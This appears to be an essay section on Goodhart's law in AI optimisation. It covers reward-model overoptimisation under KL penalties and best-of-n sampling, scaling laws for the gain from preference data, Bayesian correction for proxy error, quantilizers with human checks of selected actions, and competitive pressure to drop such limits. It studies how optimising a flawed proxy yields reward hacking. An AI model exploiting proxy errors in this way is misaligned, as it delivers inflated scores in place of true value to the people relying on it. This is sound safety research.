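A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning produces much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, so a safe limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

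These results did not give a clear rule for how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They model the true rewards of different answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

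σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the proportion of all answers that suit a given prompt. The comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has learned nothing about the rest. However hard it searches, it can do no better than pick the best answer it has information about.

The budget should therefore grow roughly as log(pM), so for best-of-n sampling, twice as many comparisons justify searching through about twice as many answers. If one answer in a thousand suits a prompt, 300,000 comparisons would justify searching through about 800.

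Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. Curves based on log M, √M and M explained 99.0, 80.3 and 57.1 per cent. With noisy labels, the √(log M) curve explained as little as 94.7 per cent, and the log M curve fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments show strongly diminishing returns to data but provide less evidence for the exact formula.

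The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it later falls. Its proxy is the exact expected reward given the comparisons, so searching beyond the data is useless but not harmful. The decline must come from differences between trained reward models and this exact expectation.

### Ideal beliefs and actual ones

A system with ideal beliefs would not need a separate limit on how strongly it optimises. *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project at AI Safety Camp, distinguishes a proxy score from the expected true utility given that score. Maximising the proxy favours options whose errors inflate the score, but maximising the expected true utility does not lead to systematic disappointment, because the calculation already allows for those errors.

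Ideal beliefs can be enough to make a system limit its own optimisation. In one of the project's examples, the size of the proxy's error varies randomly from action to action. An action with a very high proxy score has then probably been measured unusually unreliably, and expected true utility is highest at a moderate score. A Bayesian system that knew this would choose an action with a moderate score without being told to search less hard.

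Goodhart's law applies again when the designers' beliefs are wrong. Another example mixes safe actions, whose proxy scores follow true utility, with unsafe ones, whose scores do not. A system that knows which are which can avoid the unsafe actions. But if its estimate of expected utility is wrong in the same way as the proxy, maximising the estimate fails too. The team expects that adding beliefs about those beliefs would only repeat the problem one level higher. This supports Demski's worry in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* about maximising a mixture of flawed proxies. The team proposes soft optimisation as a response but had not finished testing it.

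### Letting the aggregate earn more search

Aggregation and limited search can work together, because a better aggregate overrates actions less and so can justify a smaller q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting q from the proxy's accuracy on held-out data. In the simplest version, designers find a safe q by estimating how much the proxy overrates actions from γ on average, counting underrated actions as zero, and dividing this by the largest average overstatement they will accept.

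Suppose each candidate has an independent error with variance 1, all candidates share an error with variance 0.25, and both errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Counting underestimates as zero, one candidate overrates actions by 0.45 on average, and the mean of five candidates overrates them by 0.27. If the designers accept an average overstatement of up to 5, q can be as low as 0.089 with one candidate and 0.054 with five, but no number of candidates lowers it below 0.040. These are worst-case limits, and the actual overstatement with normal errors would be much smaller. Under these limits, aggregation allows at most about twice as much search, because adding candidates doesn't reduce the shared error.

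The experiments by Coste and colleagues support the same conclusion. With noisy labels, optimising the minimum of five reward models required a much smaller KL penalty than optimising a single reward model.

Held-out data can miss rare disasters. If an action has a probability of one in a million under γ, a sample of 10,000 actions will miss it 99 per cent of the time. A harm of a million points from that action would add one point to the average hidden harm.

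Checking the actions that the system selects is more informative than checking typical ones. If people examine 300 typical actions and find none that is seriously harmful, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of typical actions are. But a 0.01-quantilizer chooses only from the top 1 per cent of actions, and almost all of those could be harmful. If people instead examine 300 of the quantilizer's own choices and find none that is seriously harmful, they can be equally confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its choices are.

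The same check also limits the harm from the next step, because halving q keeps half of the old top fraction and so can at most double the proportion of harmful choices. Designers could therefore start with a large q, have people judge a sample of the system's choices, and halve q only while the judged quality keeps rising and the checks find no serious harm. This would catch the sudden failure in the earlier example, where J-like actions already make up 10 per cent of choices at q = 0.01.

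The check must be able to detect the harm, so it needs evidence that wasn't used to learn the candidates. If the system trains on the results, the check becomes another proxy. The check also can't show that disasters are very rare, since ruling out a rate of one harmful choice in a million would take about three million clean results. For irreversible actions, people would have to judge the plans before the system carried them out, and they too might misjudge plans like J.

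### The price of restraint

The main objection to limiting optimisation is that it gives up value. How much it gives up depends on how good the best actions are. If the proxy is perfect and true utility follows a standard normal distribution, choosing from the top 1 per cent gives 2.67 on average, and choosing from the top one in a million gives 4.95. If true utility follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and minimum 1, those averages are 20 and 2,000. A quantilizer that imitates people would miss most of the value in a field like the second, especially if people almost never have the best ideas.

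Early stopping has a similar drawback when the stopping rule is too cautious, as it was in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* concedes that its method would severely limit what systems can do until designers are much better at teaching them values, and that people will be tempted to bypass the limit.

Competition makes the temptation stronger. A developer who uses q = 0.01 may lose customers to one who uses q = 0.0001, and the first developer's caution does not make the second's system safe. A limit would protect everyone only if all developers agreed to it or a rule imposed it on them, and outsiders may struggle to verify how hard a system searches.

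This argument is strongest when harder search produces better results. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the less restrained system has higher proxy scores but less true utility, so its developer has no real advantage to protect. Competitors may still copy it if customers and investors see only the scores. Independent checks of selected actions would help too, because they could show which gains were real.
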